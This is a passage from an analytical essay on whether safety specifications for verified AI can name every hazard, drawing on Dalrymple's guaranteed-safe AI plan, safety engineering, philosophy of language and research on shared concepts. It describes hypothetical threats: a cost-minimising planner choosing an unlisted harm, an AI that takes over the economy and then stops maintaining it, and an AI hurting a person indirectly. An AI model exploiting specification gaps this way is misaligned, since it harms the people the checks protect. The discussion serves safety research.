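Even a good list can omit something, as the designers at Thule omitted the moon. The omission becomes more dangerous when an AI searches for the cheapest permitted plan, because the search will select an unlisted harm whenever that harm saves money. Suppose the specification limits chlorine but doesn't mention lead, and a planner has to minimise the cost of a new water main. If lead pipe is the cheapest, the planner will choose it, even though it has no goal of poisoning anyone.

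An AI that does want to hurt someone is worse still. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* argues that closing every loophole humans can find doesn't protect a person, Steve, from a clever AI that shares his environment. A comment on *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* gives an example in which an attacker creates minds that Steve cares about and hurts them without ever telling him, so nothing crosses his boundary. A rule against this exotic attack would be easy to write, but it would only close a loophole that a human had already found.

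Some harms are hard to list because they have no clear beginning. In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, an objector imagines an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, even though the AI has violated no one's boundaries. The paper's reply is that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking that promise would be a form of theft and therefore a violation. This helps only if the AI made a promise, and it stretches "boundary" well beyond physical boundaries like skin. It also gives a verifier nothing to detect during the decades when people are losing the ability to run the economy.

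The same objector holds that no finite list of rules could ensure existential safety, because ethical behaviour can be described within many theories, perhaps infinitely many, that don't fully cover each other. That would show at most that no finite list captures ethics, while the hypothesis requires only a list that excludes catastrophe.

A specification can also forbid whatever it doesn't mention. A commenter under Dalrymple's post explained part of the plan using the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The planner must prove that its policy does this and "has no other high-level effect", with fairly high probability under every model in a large set. If a hostile AI proposes a policy with a hidden side effect, at least one of the models should predict it, and the proof will fail. But a model can predict only effects that it has terms for. If none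 of the models represents lead, adding more models that also omit it won't help. A strict ban on side effects would also block most useful work, since even a new water main changes a town in many ways.

Smaller tasks make such a ban easier to accept, and Dalrymple's plan sets a time limit on each. For the top-level policy, he suggests the limit might be some number of decades. Kolly and Segerie, explaining his plan, describe a more modest hope that the requirements will keep people safe for a few weeks until somebody finds a better solution, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The difference matters because people could become helpless over decades. Since the features score only events up to the time limit, they miss any later disaster unless one of them describes the state in which the AI leaves the world, such as whether people can still run the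 waterworks without it.

For an initial period, while the AI is building infrastructure on a planetary scale, Dalrymple would also score only the difference its actions make compared with a baseline. Some scores would otherwise be far from zero even if the AI did nothing, because people would still die of violence and disease. If 100 people would be injured without the AI and 103 with it, only three count. This makes the target feasible, but it also means that withholding a cure doesn't count as a violation. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the AI has taken over the economy and then stops maintenance, its decision counts as killing everyone when the baseline is a world in which it never took over, but as making no difference when the baseline is the AI doing nothing from that day on.

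Supporters of formal world models add that these models only have to predict the variables in the specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Critics answer that almost anything can influence a safety variable. Whether a town's water stays clean, for example, may depend on a strike at the chlorine supplier or on the next election. The supporters accept that ambitious specifications require more detailed models, but they point to narrower specifications, such as a rule that the AI must never tamper with a particular sensor. Such rules do exist, but a broader rule can require a large world model even if it is as short as "Nobody is poisoned."

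### Four kinds of safety compared

How much a description must contain, and whether anyone can ever finish it, varies a great deal from one kind of safety to another.

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. For an array of *n* items, an access to item *i*, counting from zero, is within bounds exactly when 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. The verifier must also track which blocks of memory the program has reserved or released. The rules of the programming language define every violation, so the list of violations is complete unless the hardware behaves differently from the verifier's model of it.

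An electricity grid runs at a fixed frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, and large deviations damage equipment or cause blackouts. To a good approximation, the frequency *f* changes at the rate

d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ (*P*gen − *P*load) / (2*HS*),

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, *P*gen and *P*load are the power generated and consumed, *S* is the total rating of the generators, and *H* measures, in seconds, how much energy their rotation stores. If *H* is 5 seconds and the grid suddenly loses generation equal to a tenth of *S*, the frequency starts to fall by half a hertz per second. Nobody could list everything that might cause such a loss, from storms to hackers to a bad software update. But all of these causes affect the frequency through the few quantities in the equation, so the list of variables can be closed even though the list of causes can't. (This holds only for frequency. A grid can also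 fail because its voltage collapses.)

No short equation covers all the ways a medicine can cause harm. Toxicity depends on the dose, the patient's organs and genes, other drugs, and much else. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, seemed remarkably safe for adults, but it caused severe malformations in thousands of children whose mothers took it in early pregnancy. Doctors had the words to describe this danger in a single sentence, but they didn't know about it until after the drug was in use. Regulators still can't be sure that their list of side effects is complete.

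Manipulation of a population is even harder to describe, because people disagree about which facts to include. The relevant facts include what people believe, how they came to believe it, and which kinds of influence are legitimate. In the seven test cases, Dalrymple said that offering someone a bad trade after they had seen somebody else's advertisement definitely wouldn't violate a boundary, while showing them the advertisement might. He called this a weak point of the whole concept. He suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people, by rejecting any action that supervisory AIs of human ability can interpret as a meaningful message. That would block the main channel for manipulation without requiring a definition of it, but it would also rule out any system whose job is to talk to people. Another remedy uses a criterion for deception that treats mental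 states as beliefs about the world, which he admitted is not entirely accurate scientifically.

| Kind of safety | What the description must cover | Can the list be closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety of a program | Reserved memory, array lengths, every access | Yes, by the rules of the language |
| Frequency of a power grid | Generation, consumption, stored rotational energy | Nearly, for variables but not for causes |
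| Toxicity of a medicine | Dose, bodily processes, differences between patients | No, but each hazard is easy to add once known |
| Manipulation of a population | Beliefs, how they form, legitimate influence | No, and people dispute what belongs on it |

The semantic sufficiency hypothesis is most likely to hold for the kinds of safety in the first two rows. Existential safety includes elements of all four kinds, since an AI could endanger humanity by exploiting a memory error, shutting down a grid, releasing a toxin or persuading people to do any of these things.

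### How safety engineers handle incomplete lists

Engineers had to deal with unlisted hazards long before anyone proposed to verify AI. In safety engineering, a hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how engineers deal with unlisted hazards in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and acknowledge that hazard analysis "is not an exact science".

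Some methods are meant to help analysts think of hazards they might otherwise miss. In HAZOP, analysts ask what might happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI the prompts may need to include "is a lie" and "is biased". Another method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, also covers the people and institutions around the machine. When Jatho and colleagues applied it to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, they found social hazards in both that nobody had recognised. Carmakers also run large programmes of simulation and road testing to discover situations they hadn't imagined.

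Every remedy can also create a hazard. Engineers who install sprinklers to guard against fire must then consider what happens when the sprinklers fail. They repeat the analysis as the design changes, keep the critical parts small and separate, and add further layers of protection in case one fails.

Testing can't establish that the list is complete. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Airliners are required to have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and demonstrating that rate would take about 115,000 years of testing. Airlines instead combine close study of the design with mandatory incident reporting, and regulators order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A statistical model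 by Bishop suggests that finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if it keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

This process depends on surviving the failures from which engineers learn. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that recovering from failure won't work if the failure is existential or irreversible, though they think the same techniques could provide early warnings and detect near misses. They consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative, and prefer to surround unreliable AI components with simpler guards. The guards also need well-defined safety requirements, because otherwise they can't detect that something has gone wrong. For the automated economy, somebody must therefore decide in advance how much loss of human skill should trigger a warning.

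## Whether every safety-relevant difference can be put into words

Once engineers have thought of a hazard, they must be able to state it (the expressibility condition) and keep the statement short enough to use (brevity). Philosophers and linguists were debating expressibility long before AI verification became a goal, and some held that natural language can express anything.

### How far language reaches

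In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski described everyday language as universal. He thought people could use it to discuss anything they could meaningfully discuss in another language, because its vocabulary isn't fixed. When physicists discover a particle, they name it, and the name becomes part of English, as decimals, chemical formulas and differential equations have. But everyday language also allows sentences such as "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false, so Tarski concluded that nobody can use the word "true" consistently across a whole natural language. Engineers can leave such paradoxical sentences out of many safety specifications. A more important limit is that Tarski only compared languages with each other. Even if English can express whatever other languages can, the world could still have features that no language describes.

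The philosopher John Searle argued in 1969 that "whatever can be meant can be said", which he called the principle of expressibility. If a friend asks whether you are going to the movies and you answer "Yes", you mean "I am going to the movies" and could have said so in full. The principle covers only what a speaker already has in mind, so it doesn't apply to a hazard that nobody has thought of.

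Navarro-Reyes, in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, criticises the principle using Searle's own notion of the Background, which is roughly everything people take for granted when they understand a sentence. In one of Searle's examples, a lawnmower is a suitable tool for someone told to "cut the grass" but not for someone told to "cut the cake". The speaker could add "with a knife", but she would still be assuming that the listener won't use a knife he has just gutted a fish with. If every sentence relies on unstated assumptions, no sentence states everything its speaker means. This is tolerable in a safety specification as long as the wording separates safe from unsafe outcomes among those that could actually occur.

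The philosopher of language Jerrold Katz made the strongest claim, arguing in the 1970s that every natural language has a sentence for every proposition (the content a sentence expresses). He called this the principle of effability, and held that people at a loss for words are failing to use their language to its full capacity. Some evidence suggests that people can get around gaps in vocabulary. The linguist Roman Jakobson reported that in Chukchee, a language of north-eastern Siberia, a screw was a "rotating nail" and chalk was "writing soap". Edward Keenan, Katz's main opponent, argued that languages do differ in what they can express. Verification doesn't depend on who was right, because engineers need only one language that can describe the hazard. The linguist Edward Sapir raised a more relevant limit. He thought all languages equally capable of conveying experience, but only as far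 as words can convey it at all.

### The counting argument

There is a mathematical argument that language has too few sentences to describe every property. A sentence is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so one could in principle list all sentences by length, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection countable if a numbered list can include all its members. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers, the points on a continuous scale, are not countable. For every real number *r* there is a property of being greater than *r*, such as containing more than *r* milligrams of chlorine per litre. So there are more properties than sentences, and almost all of these properties have no sentence of their own.

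In *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, Hofweber denies that this argument is decisive, because what a phrase expresses can depend on context. Ancient Greek had no phrase that always means "tasting better than Diet Pepsi", but a speaker with a Diet Pepsi in front of him could have pointed at it and said the Greek for "tasting better than this". Similarly, "greater than this" expresses a different property for each number that "this" refers to, so countably many phrases can express uncountably many properties.

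Hofweber defends a theory on which properties are, in a common metaphor, shadows of predicates (phrases such as "is a dog"). To do so, he lets the context supply any object, including objects that no speaker could single out. In *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology*, Schindler (2021) raises a problem for Hofweber's account of inexpressible properties. However that dispute is settled, a verifier can't use a context that nobody can arrange, and nobody can point to one real number and exclude the numbers very close to it. But engineers can arrange some contexts. "The water must not contain more of this than the sample in bottle 7" is a usable rule even if no chemist has identified what is in the bottle.

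A simpler reply is that expressibility doesn't require a separate sentence for every property. For the chlorine limit of 10/3 mg/L, finite decimals were enough to separate safe water from unsafe, and there are only countably many finite decimals. The counting argument would be more troubling if safe and unsafe concentrations were scattered along the scale without any pattern, because then no finite rule could sort them. Toxic concentrations aren't scattered like that, so the waterworks can set its cutoff slightly below the limit and reject only a little safe water.

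Hofweber also discusses what he calls the inductive argument. English can express properties that older languages couldn't, and there is no reason to think this process has ended, so English probably lacks predicates that future languages will have. Nobody can give an example, because describing the missing property in English would already express it.

This argument is more relevant to safety than the one about real numbers, because the next serious hazard may involve something nobody has a word for. Hofweber's discussion of quarks suggests how people could still refer to it. Nobody in 1600 had a word for quarks, but physicists could have introduced one as "the kind of thing that causes these effects on the measuring instrument". People can name a danger by its effects in the same way. In Vienna in 1847, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis blamed childbed fever on "cadaverous particles" and made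 doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime after dissecting corpses. Deaths fell sharply, although he knew nothing of the bacteria responsible. This method works only after somebody has noticed the effects, and many women had died before Semmelweis did.

Hofweber asks in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* whether there are truths that creatures like us could not, even in principle, think or say. If there are, and safety depends on one of them, then the semantic sufficiency hypothesis is false, but nobody could state the counterexample. People could still describe the resulting harm, such as illness or death. Descriptions would therefore fail in practice only if the cause gave no describable sign before the harm occurred.

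### What an approximate description costs

Allowing some error answers the argument from real numbers, but approximate descriptions can still be extremely long. Suppose a chemical plant's safety depends on 20 variables, such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates, and that ten levels of each are precise enough. There are then 10²⁰ combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years. Using twenty levels instead of ten would multiply the number of combinations by 2²⁰, or about a million.

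In general, the engineers can't avoid listing all the combinations by finding a shorter summary. A full table needs one binary digit (bit) for each combination, to mark it safe or unsafe, which makes 10²⁰ bits. There are 2ⁿ possible tables of *n* bits but far fewer strings at least ten bits shorter, so in any given language fewer than one table in 500 has a description that short. At eight bits per character, most tables would fill about 12 trillion books of a million characters each. Every table satisfies expressibility, since it is a long list of simple sentences, but nobody could write or read it.

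A short description exists only when the danger has some structure. If the plant is safe whenever each variable stays below its own limit, 20 short sentences are enough. If some pairs of variables are dangerous together, the engineers need at most 19,000 entries (190 pairs with 100 combinations each), which is long but feasible. For trios, the maximum is more than a million. Pharmacists face the same problem. Databases of drug interactions mostly list pairs, so a patient who takes six drugs at once may be taking a combination that nobody has studied.

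There is reason to expect structure in much of the physical world. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that people can understand the world only because it allows coarse-graining, which means treating a vast number of detailed states as one. Engineers can predict how a gas will expand without following each molecule. In a world without such regularities, the shortest description of an event would be the event itself. Li adds that learning from experience would also be impossible, because the same detailed situation would almost never occur twice. The chance of a repeat among *T* observations, if each is equally likely to be any of |*X*| possibilities, is approximately

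1 − exp(−*T*² / (2|*X*|)).

An operator who reads the plant's 20 dials once a second for 80 years has about a 3 percent chance of ever seeing the same combination twice. If the combinations were unrelated to one another, the operator would learn almost nothing in a lifetime about which ones are dangerous.

Li also claims that any thinking system with limited energy must end up using discrete symbols, so that language and logic are physical necessities. This claim is much less secure because it depends on a limit on the complexity of state changes, which Li postulates. Even if the claim were true, the symbols might not correspond to any human words. The calculation about the dials supports the weaker conclusion that anyone who predicts danger successfully must be grouping situations somehow. Engineers have to find out for each kind of hazard whether a short English description captures the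 grouping.

### Skill, perception and motion

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi is the usual source for the claim that some knowledge resists description altogether. He called it tacit knowledge and summed it up by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side on which they are falling, and few of them can say so, let alone give the formula. For a lean of angle θ at speed *v*, the curve they must follow has radius *r*, where

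1/*r* = *g* tan θ / *v*²

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. So what the cyclist knows can be stated, at least in part, although not by the cyclist, and reading the formula won't teach anyone to ride. A verifier that has to check whether a bicycle will leave its lane on a bend needs the formula, and has no use for the skill.

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel sees no reason to believe that a linguistic description gives a complete picture of the physical world. He points out that people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, because the moves determine the position on the board, but nobody can sweep a floor or drive a car that way. He is probably right, but safety doesn't require a complete picture. A care robot needs a great deal of skill to lift someone gently out of bed, and no manual could supply all of it, but whether the robot injures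 the person depends largely on how hard it presses and where. ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification for robots that work alongside people, already limits force and pressure for different parts of the body. Those limits cover much of what a verifier would need to rule out bruises and fractures, even though they leave out nearly everything a good nurse knows about lifting.

A harder case is an expert who recognises danger without being able to say how. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was hosing down what looked like a kitchen fire. The lieutenant suddenly ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed into a burning basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein questioned him and learned that the room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, that the fire had been strangely quiet, and that the water had had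 little effect on it. These signs are easy to put into words, but nobody had done so at the time of the fire.

Until someone has conducted such an interview, the lieutenant's alarm can serve as the description. A verifier can act on the sentence "The lieutenant wants everyone out" if engineers know how often he is right. But this uses the lieutenant as a sensor. He has to be in the room, so his judgment is of little use for checking a plan in advance, and he can't review thousands of plans an hour.

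Sometimes an interview turns up nothing because the expert is responding to a faint pattern spread across everything in view. A photograph with a million pixels and three colour values per pixel is three million numbers. Anyone can print them, so expressibility holds, but nobody could read the printout as a description. This matters only when the danger depends on the fine detail. A verifier deciding whether a car may reverse needs to know whether a child is behind it, which one short sentence can convey. But a tumour on a scan may differ from healthy tissue only in texture, and even a specialist who finds it reliably may have no short description of the difference. Such cases are among the best evidence against the hypothesis, although they count against brevity, not expressibility.

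Spatial detail can be stated in text, even when text is an inconvenient format for a model to work in. *The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026) argues that language models lack an internal sense of continuous space and have to guess at geometry in words. Magnan and Kozlowski gave a small language model a separate workspace in which each flat object is a list of 37 numbers, five for its position, orientation and size and 32 for its shape. Those numbers would fit on a few lines of a page. They keep the numbers out of the text because repeatedly converting them to words and back would lose precision, but this doesn't limit what words can state. They also had to block the model's access to the earlier text when it answered, because otherwise it could solve problems verbally. Given a triangle at −0.6 on a line, a cup at 0.2 and an instruction to move the triangle 0.8 to the right, a capable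 model can add −0.6 and 0.8 and conclude that the triangle ends up at the cup, without using the workspace.

Continuous motion also has compact descriptions, such as the one-line equation for the frequency of a power grid. Prediction is harder in systems where small errors grow quickly. If the error in predicting a swinging double pendulum grows tenfold every second, each extra second of prediction requires one more correct digit in the starting position. Fifteen digits are easy to write down but practically impossible to measure, since the last ones would refer to distances smaller than an atom. Prediction therefore fails because the starting position can't be ascertained precisely enough. A conservative verifier would instead keep people out of reach of the pendulum's arms, which requires knowing only their length.

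### What models learn about the physical world from text

The current dispute about language and the physical world is mostly about whether a system can understand the world after learning from text, not whether text can describe it. Such a system may fail to learn something that a person could have stated. For example, it could read every book in a library without learning where a particular woman keeps her peanut butter, though someone could tell it in one sentence. Only things that nobody can state count against the semantic sufficiency hypothesis.

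The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum, in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), gives the clearest example of doubting that language is enough for intelligence while showing how much it can describe. He points out that mice navigate and handle objects without language, using brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. He is sceptical that enlarging language models is the best route to human-like intelligence. As evidence that these models' abilities are uneven, he reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100 percent on the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, but less than 75 percent on a mathematics contest for third and fourth graders.

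His group nevertheless found that verbal descriptions can carry a good deal of physical information. Earlier researchers had shown people pictures of tables with stacks of red and yellow blocks and asked which colour would mostly fall off if someone bumped the table. A program that simulated the physics predicted their answers well. Tenenbaum's group replaced the pictures with verbal descriptions, some as vague as "a tall stack of red blocks" and others with exact numbers and positions. A language model translated each description into code for a simulation. The results, averaged over several translations and several runs, matched people's judgments almost as well as in the study with pictures. The study didn't compare the simulation with where real blocks landed, and scientists had written part of the code by hand, but the descriptions evidently contained most of what people needed to make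 such a judgment. By contrast, a study from January 2025 that Tenenbaum cites found that pictures weren't enough for models trained on both images and text, which could name the blocks' colours but did poorly at matching people's judgments about whether a stack was stable.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues in general terms that language is a lossy record of the world. It models a text *x* as the output of a random process that depends on the state of the world *s*, written *P*(*x* | *s*). Many states can produce similar texts, so a reader cannot infer the state from the text with certainty, and more data may not fully remove the ambiguity. The argument is sound for a system that must learn from whatever people have already written, but it applies less to someone who can ask for another sentence. For example, if the word "moderate" does not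 show whether the water is safe, they can ask for a meter reading, which can be given in the same language and can resolve the question.

Their own experiment also shows that a text can contain more information than a language model can use. They invented a game called FLUX, specified it entirely in English, and built a simulator from the rules. Agents trained in the simulator by trial and error won about 79 percent of their games. Language models that worked directly from the text won about 11 percent, partly because they lost track of the state of play and made illegal moves. The English rules contained everything needed to build the simulator, so the language models did not fail because the description was incomplete. However, a game invented in words is an easy case, so the result is little evidence that text can fully describe a kitchen.

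*World Models* (2026), a survey, makes a stronger claim, that textual descriptions cannot capture fine spatial relationships, continuous dynamics or precise measurements. This is a fair criticism of ordinary captions such as "a cup near the edge of the table", but it is false of natural language in the sense used here, which includes "The cup's centre is 3.2 centimetres from the edge". The survey also reports that language models' predictions get worse over longer time horizons. That is a serious problem if a language model serves as the world model, but a language model might still do well at translating descriptions for a simulator, as one did with the coloured blocks.

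Some evidence suggests that text contains more about the physical world than one might expect. Magnan and Kozlowski taught their model the outlines of 2,840 everyday things, sorted into about 50 basic shapes. It then produced suitable outlines for things not in that training, including an umbrella and a croissant, which suggests that the original language model had already learned something about their shapes from text. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise credits models trained only to predict data with substantial knowledge of the world. However, *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) argues that physical exploration provides a geometric basis that collections of text cannot supply. Even if that is true, it concerns how a system acquires its sense of direction and position, and engineers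 can still write down the positions.

Adding pictures or video doesn't necessarily make up for what text lacks. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tested whether models that accept both video and text could work out an unfamiliar physical law from examples. Almost all of them did much worse when the examples contradicted what they had learned in training. The paper also compared video alone with video plus text, and found that what ability the models had came largely from language. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes mistakes about everyday physics largely to the limits of text. Yet one remedy it lists is further training on text that states the properties and positions of objects and the laws they obey. To the extent that this remedy works, part of the problem was that nobody had written these facts down.

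A few writers reject the demand for physical knowledge. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that a reader can nearly always infer meaning from how texts relate to each other, and treats language as a self-contained universe of texts rather than a map of the physical world. That may be a good account of how language models work, but it offers little to a verifier, who could know everything about how people use the word "peanut" and still be unable to tell which of two unlabelled jars contains peanuts.

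Gaps in what a system learned from text matter if engineers ask it to write the descriptions. People seldom write down what everyone present can see, such as a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove. A language model that has read millions of recipes may therefore leave the handle out of its description of the kitchen, even though "The handle is over the edge" would have been enough for the verifier to stop the robot from walking past.

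## Whether people and machines mean the same things by the same words

A robot may receive the sentence "The handle is over the edge" and still knock the pan over because its world model attaches the word "handle" to the wrong part of the pan. The writer and the machine would then mean different things by the same word, which is a separate problem from vagueness. Even if everyone agreed exactly where a handle begins and ends, two readers might still connect the word with different objects, and two well-known philosophical arguments hold that nothing people say or do could rule this out.

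### Quine's rabbit and Putnam's jars

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning a language that no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might instead mean an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point to the ears, then to the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But he would first have to translate "is the same as", and the speaker's answers might fit equally well if the expression he chose meant "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that linguists could write conflicting translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed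 to say, and he called this the indeterminacy of translation.

Much of this indeterminacy is harmless for verification. One reader may take "The woman is in the kitchen" to be about a woman and another to be about a stage in a woman's life, but the sentence is true in the same situations on both readings, so it separates the same safe worlds from the same unsafe ones. Quine thought that translation manuals could also diverge more seriously, over theoretical sentences far removed from what speakers can observe. The safety case for a nuclear reactor contains many such sentences.

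Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion using model theory, the branch of logic that studies how the words of a formal language can stand for things. Suppose jar A contains peanuts and jar B contains jam. An interpretation *I* assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. Let π be a rule that reshuffles the objects in the world, for instance by swapping the two jars and leaving everything else alone. Then define a new interpretation *J*:

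*J*(name) = π(*I*(name)), and *J*(predicate) = {π(*x*) : *x* ∈ *I*(predicate)}.

Under *J*, "jar A" stands for the jar of jam. "Contains peanuts" also applies to the jar of jam and not to the jar of peanuts, so "Jar A contains peanuts" is still true. Every other sentence keeps its truth value too, so nobody can discover which interpretation a speaker uses by asking which sentences she accepts. Mixing the two interpretations is dangerous for a verifier, because a machine that took its names from *J* and its predicates from *I* would approve the jar of peanuts.

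Putnam's full argument, in *Models and Reality* (1980), is more ambitious:

1. Suppose people had an ideal theory, free of contradictions and correct about every observation anyone could make.
2. By standard theorems of logic, such a theory has a model (a collection of objects of which it is true) with exactly as many members as the world, provided that both are infinite.
3. Match the members of the model one to one with the things in the world, and let each word stand for whatever the matching gives it.
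4. On that interpretation, the theory is true of the world.
5. If only the theory and the observations settle what the words stand for, this interpretation is as good as any other, so the ideal theory cannot be false.

If Putnam were right, a world model that agreed with every possible camera image could not be wrong about what lies behind the camera. The obvious objection is that "jar" stands for jars because jars cause people to say "jar". Putnam replied that this only adds a sentence to the theory, and that "cause" can be reinterpreted as easily as "jar". Critics answered that the causal connection itself determines what "jar" stands for, whether or not anybody states it.

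### Natural categories and the meanings children learn

David Lewis gave a different reply in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argued that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others because they follow real similarities, and that a correct interpretation must assign words to natural groups as far as it can while still making most of what people say true. Reshuffled predicates usually pick out unrelated things, so ordinary interpretations meet this constraint better. Lewis insisted that the world itself imposes the constraint, so Putnam cannot reinterpret it as he could another sentence.

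Lewis measured naturalness by how long a definition has to be when it uses only the most basic properties, such as mass and charge. This measure excludes the wildest interpretations but does little to decide between similar ones, and safety often depends on that choice. For example, botanists classify peanuts as legumes rather than nuts, while most people who buy food consider them nuts. Both groupings are reasonably natural, and both would take an enormous definition in terms of mass and charge, but a label that said "contains no nuts" in the botanist's sense could kill someone with a peanut allergy.

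*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) develops an idea related to Lewis's, starting from how children learn words. Suppose a child sees the world as pictures of a million bits each. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, and in principle a word might apply to any set of them. Each example labelled "cup" or "not a cup" rules out half of the remaining sets, so the child would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ examples to find the right one, more than there are atoms in the known universe. Real children often manage with one or two, so something must have narrowed the possible meanings before they heard the word. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that children first group what they see and then attach words to the groups.

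The argument shows that something narrows down what a word could mean, but not what does the narrowing. It could be structure in the world, which any learner would find, or expectations that evolution built into human brains, which a machine might lack. The list of possible meanings also doesn't have to be short, as long as children and adults consider the same few meanings likely.

To find out when two learners must end up with the same groups, Wentworth and Lorell set three conditions:

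- Both learners make the same predictions about new cases.
- Once you know which group something belongs to, its features tell you nothing more about each other. (Knowing that an animal is a cat already explains why whiskers and purring go together.)
- You can still identify the group with confidence when any one feature is hidden, as you can recognise a cat that isn't purring.

If all three conditions hold, each learner's groups determine the other's. The last two can hold approximately, but then the match is also approximate. To test this, Lorell ran a standard grouping program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 irises. Each grouping carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one grouping left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other. This is an easy test, because both runs used the same program and the same flowers, and the program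 assumes the second condition. Even so, about a seventh of the information in one grouping couldn't be recovered from the other. If two learners disagree to a similar extent about a word in a safety specification, the cases they disagree on might be the ones that matter for safety.

Wentworth and Lorell also sketch how the idea might extend to solid objects. A simulation of a moving teacup tracks every particle, but a learner can replace nearly all of that data with the cup's shape, which can be recovered from any single moment, and its path, which can be recovered from any one particle. On this account, nouns such as "teacup" stand for groups of similar shapes, and expressions such as "free fall" stand for groups of similar paths. They acknowledge that the sketch doesn't specify which features of a shape a learner should compare, doesn't yet handle several objects at once, and doesn't cover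 adjectives or things that bend. They also don't know how to handle learners whose predictions differ slightly, as those of all real learners do. A reader of the post added that people have far more concepts than they can communicate, and can communicate far more than they have words for, so a theory of word meanings would cover only a small part of what goes on in a mind.

### Whether machines converge on the same categories

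Wentworth's work is part of a larger project to test what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that only a small summary of any physical system matters to things far away from it, that these summaries correspond to the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide range of learning systems will find roughly the same summaries. For a gas, the summary is little more than its pressure and temperature. If the hypothesis is true, an AI that predicts well what happens in kitchens probably has something like the category "peanut", and engineers only have to find it.

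The hypothesis would be much less plausible if researchers built two very different systems that predicted the same surroundings equally well but found no simple translation between their categories. It would also be less plausible if systems' categories moved further from human ones as their predictions improved. Agreement between two language models is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis than agreement between very different systems, because both models learned from text in which people had already sorted the world into categories such as cups and peanuts.

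Most of the available tests are of this weaker kind. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that models trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. Jha and colleagues (2025) reported that they could translate between the numerical codes that different models produce for texts, without learning from matched pairs of codes. Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people in classic psychology experiments. The models' broad categories resembled people's, but the models did poorly on finer judgments, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) reports that Gröger and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent overall convergence to a side effect of the models' scale. After correcting for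 this, they still found agreement about which items are close neighbours. If that result holds up, models agree that a cup is like a mug but not necessarily on how cups relate to everything else.

Dalla Riva also gives a mathematical reason to expect only limited convergence. Let *W* be the state of the world, *C* the text so far and *Y* the next word. A model encodes the state as *X*, perhaps merging several states into one. The lowest average error it can then achieve is

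*H*(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + *I*(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*).

The first term is the uncertainty about the next word that remains even when the state is fully known. The second is the extra error from merging states, and it is zero exactly when the model merges only states that the training texts never distinguish. Training for accuracy alone therefore gives a model no reason to keep distinctions that the texts don't make. If there is also pressure towards simplicity, the model first loses the distinctions that improve its predictions least. This should worry safety engineers, because a difference that matters in one recipe in a million hardly affects average error.

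Dalla Riva checked the formula on very small models and on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages, where the "state of the world" was the language of the text. The extra error matched the formula exactly. The experiments aren't meant to represent large models, and the theorem describes the best possible predictor, which real training may not reach.

### The diamond in the vault

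Even if a machine does distinguish two situations, its answers to questions in English may not reflect the difference. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). "Latent" here means present inside the system but not visible in its output.

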